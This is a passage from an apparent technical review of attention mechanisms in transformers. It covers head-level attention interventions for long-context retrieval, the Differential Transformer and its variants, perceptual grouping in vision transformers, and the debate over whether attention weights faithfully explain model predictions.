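They then changed the attention of the top 20 heads. If a head gave the relevant document a share s of its attention, they replaced it with s^τ and rescaled the rest. With τ = 0.1, a share of 0.2 becomes 0.85. A very large τ reduces the share to nearly zero.

| Documents in the prompt | Change to attention | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant one only | None | 84.7 |
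| All 20 | None | 59.4 |
| All 20 | Forced towards the relevant one | 91.6 |
| All 20 | Forced away from it | 32.0 |
| All 20 | Focus directions | 67.1 |
| The 19 others only | None | 27.6 |

This is good evidence that attention in a few heads controls which document the model uses. Changing fewer than 20 random heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3%. Forcing attention towards the relevant document also worked better than removing the other 19 documents, so it does more than undo the distraction.

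Forcing attention requires someone to label the relevant document. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues trained two vectors for each head, called focus directions, and added them to the head's queries and keys, so the model had to find the relevant document itself. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.1%, a gain about a quarter as large as the one from forcing attention.

The extra attention came mainly from the sink. In one of the top heads, a moderate push raised the relevant document's share from 0.20 to 0.32 and lowered the sink's from 0.25 to 0.12. The combined share of the irrelevant documents rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.45. If the head had redistributed the sink's attention in proportion to the existing shares, the relevant share would have been about 0.23 and the irrelevant share 0.50. The directions therefore favour the relevant document, but mostly by amplifying it. This suppresses the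 irrelevant documents relative to the relevant one but does not stop the head from attending to them.

At roughly three times the intervention's best strength, accuracy fell to 45.8%, and a single irrelevant document could get as much attention in the top head as the relevant one. The gains on other tasks were also small. On a benchmark with 32,000-token prompts, the best of four settings raised the average scores of five models by 0.04 to 0.74 points. With 64,000-token prompts, two of the models did not improve under any setting.

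*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports a very different result from increasing attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation. These tokens received 16 to 24% more attention, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B and may have become worse in Llama-3.2-3B. A fourth model had mixed results that roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive.

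The two studies are compatible. Dangal and Shakya changed every head and did not target text relevant to a question. When Zhu and colleagues forced attention in 600 heads instead of 20, accuracy also fell below the level with no intervention. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although they tested predictions over much longer distances.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

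Other researchers have changed the architecture. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Transformer*, argue that ordinary transformers give too much attention to irrelevant context. Their model computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, in each head and subtracts one from the other:

output = (A₁ − λA₂) · V

where V contains what the head reads from each position and λ is a learned number. Suppose A₁ gives 0.6 to a relevant token and 0.4 to an irrelevant one, while A₂ gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the results are 0.5 and 0, so the irrelevant token drops out. With λ = 0.8, they are 0.44 and −0.24, and the head writes the opposite of what it reads from the irrelevant token.

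Ye and colleagues report better language modelling than with ordinary transformers, which they attribute to cancelled noise and sparser attention. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) trained their own differential transformer in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*. The two maps were similar for most tokens and differed more on those with the highest scores, as one would expect if the subtraction removes shared noise. But outside the bottom layers, fewer of the resulting weights were near zero than in an ordinary transformer, and many were negative.

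Kong and colleagues therefore attribute the benefits to negative weights, less overlap between heads and smoother training. *NDT* (2026) disputes the noise account more directly and proposes adding specialised attention maps instead of subtracting them.

To bring similar benefits to existing models, Kong and colleagues trained a small correction to the output of selected heads. The correction raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B on 11 language benchmarks from 60.2 to 64.2. Two of the benchmarks account for about nine tenths of that gain, so the result is weak evidence of a general improvement in selection.

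Ordinary attention heads can learn a similar subtraction. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes pairs of heads in one layer that read the same positions and write in opposite directions. When both heads attend to the same irrelevant sound, their outputs partly cancel.

The subtraction does not separate two features at one position because, as *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025) points out, both maps weight the same content. If a position has ink 1 and word 3, a final weight of −0.24 contributes −0.24 for ink and −0.72 for word, so the head subtracts the ink as well as the word. Selective Attention, a related design in which a token can lower the attention that later tokens give to an earlier one, also acts on whole positions.

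*DiffCLIP* (2025) applies the differential design to CLIP, and *Differential Mamba* (2025) applies it to an architecture without attention. In January 2026, Ye, Dong and colleagues released *Differential Transformer V2*, mainly to make the model faster and its training more stable. In the first version, λ does not vary with the prompt, but V2 computes it for each token and head. An instruction could therefore control how much a head subtracts, though the design alone does not show that it does.

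### Grouping by similarity

Attention can also perform perceptual grouping, which is different from selecting by task. Mehrani and Tsotsos titled their 2023 paper *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) cites it for the more cautious claim that attention in vision transformers does some perceptual grouping. It adds that, in models trained without labels, the patches most similar to a given patch are likely to lie on the same object.

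Grouping similar patches would not help a network name the ink colour of a printed word. If patches of the word RED attend to one another because they look alike, they exchange information about both colour and shape. A vision transformer that receives only an image also has no instruction, so its attention cannot depend on which feature someone later asks about.

This objection does not apply to language models, where the vector that forms the query can contain information about the task. It may still apply in part to models that process both images and text. If the image comes before the question, or passes through a separate image encoder first, some of the attention among image patches happens before the question can affect it.

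### Do attention weights explain an answer?

Researchers have long used attention weights to explain why a model gave an answer. Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in 2019. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarises one of their main arguments, that very different attention weights can produce equivalent predictions. Suppose three tokens contribute the values 1, 2 and 3. A head outputs 2 whether it puts all its attention on the second token or divides it equally between the first and third.

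Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that this does not rule out attention as an explanation, because the weights can explain a prediction without being the only possible explanation. In the example, a head that attended to the second token did get its output from there, even though another head could have produced the same output differently.

The disagreement was partly about what an explanation should do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers came to distinguish plausible explanations from those faithful to what the model computes, and then began testing faithfulness by changing attention heads. A 2025 survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, still calls the attempts to settle the debate inconclusive. Dangal and Shakya also note that the original studies mostly used encoder models that classify text, which differ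 from today's language models.

Even a faithful attention weight doesn't measure what the head copies from a token. A token with weight 0.6 and a copied vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a token with weight 0.1 and a copied vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. Newer methods therefore measure the length of each token's contribution, and some also include the MLPs. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes another method that multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how much the output would respond to a small change in that weight.

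*LLMs Explain't* (2026) argues that vectors lose their connection to individual words as layers mix in other information. If an early head copies information about a distractor to a comma's position, a later head can read it there without attending to the distractor itself. Low attention to a distractor therefore doesn't prove that the model has suppressed it. Similarly, the denoising head that Cho and colleagues examined attended mostly to the new item, so its attention pattern alone would not have revealed its effect on the task.

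### What attention can produce

The table shows how these arguments apply to the six mechanisms. "Alone" means that the instruction changes only attention weights and that no MLP or rescaling contributes to the suppression.

| Mechanism | Can attention produce it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routing | Alone | Heads that copy the distractor give its position less weight |
| Cancellation | Alone | A head writes the opposite of the distractor |
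| Relative suppression | Alone, within limits | Heads that copy the relevant feature give it more weight |
| Attenuation | Alone, but only by partial cancellation at the source | Otherwise, an MLP has to compute the distractor more weakly |
| Removal | With other parts | Attention brings in the context, and an MLP then does not compute the distractor |
| Non-reading | Only in attention scores | In an MLP, a gate has to ignore the distractor |

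Relative suppression is limited because an attention weight cannot exceed one. A head that already gives the ink's position a weight of 0.5 can at most double the ink's contribution. Increasing that contribution from 1 to 4, as in the earlier example, would require a head that starts at 0.25 or lower, several heads acting together, or an MLP.

An attention head at the word's own position could attenuate the word by attending to that position and writing the negative of what it reads there. If the word's signal has a strength of 3 and the attention weight is 0.8, the head subtracts 2.4 and leaves 0.6. This works only if the instruction comes before the word. To remove the word completely, this head would need a weight of exactly one, which softmax approaches but does not reach. The remainder could still be too small for a probe to find.

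Not computing a feature is easier than removing it afterwards. The experiments on conflicts between memory and context suggest something like this, since attention to the context stops later MLPs from promoting the memorised answer. The MLPs determine whether that answer forms, based on information that attention supplies.

Whether a distractor is ignored depends on the component that receives it. In a Stroop task, an attention score can ignore the word because the query responds only to the ink color. But if an MLP receives a vector that contains the word at full strength, only the MLP's own weights and gates can keep it from responding to the word. Attention can still help by supplying the task feature that closes the gate.
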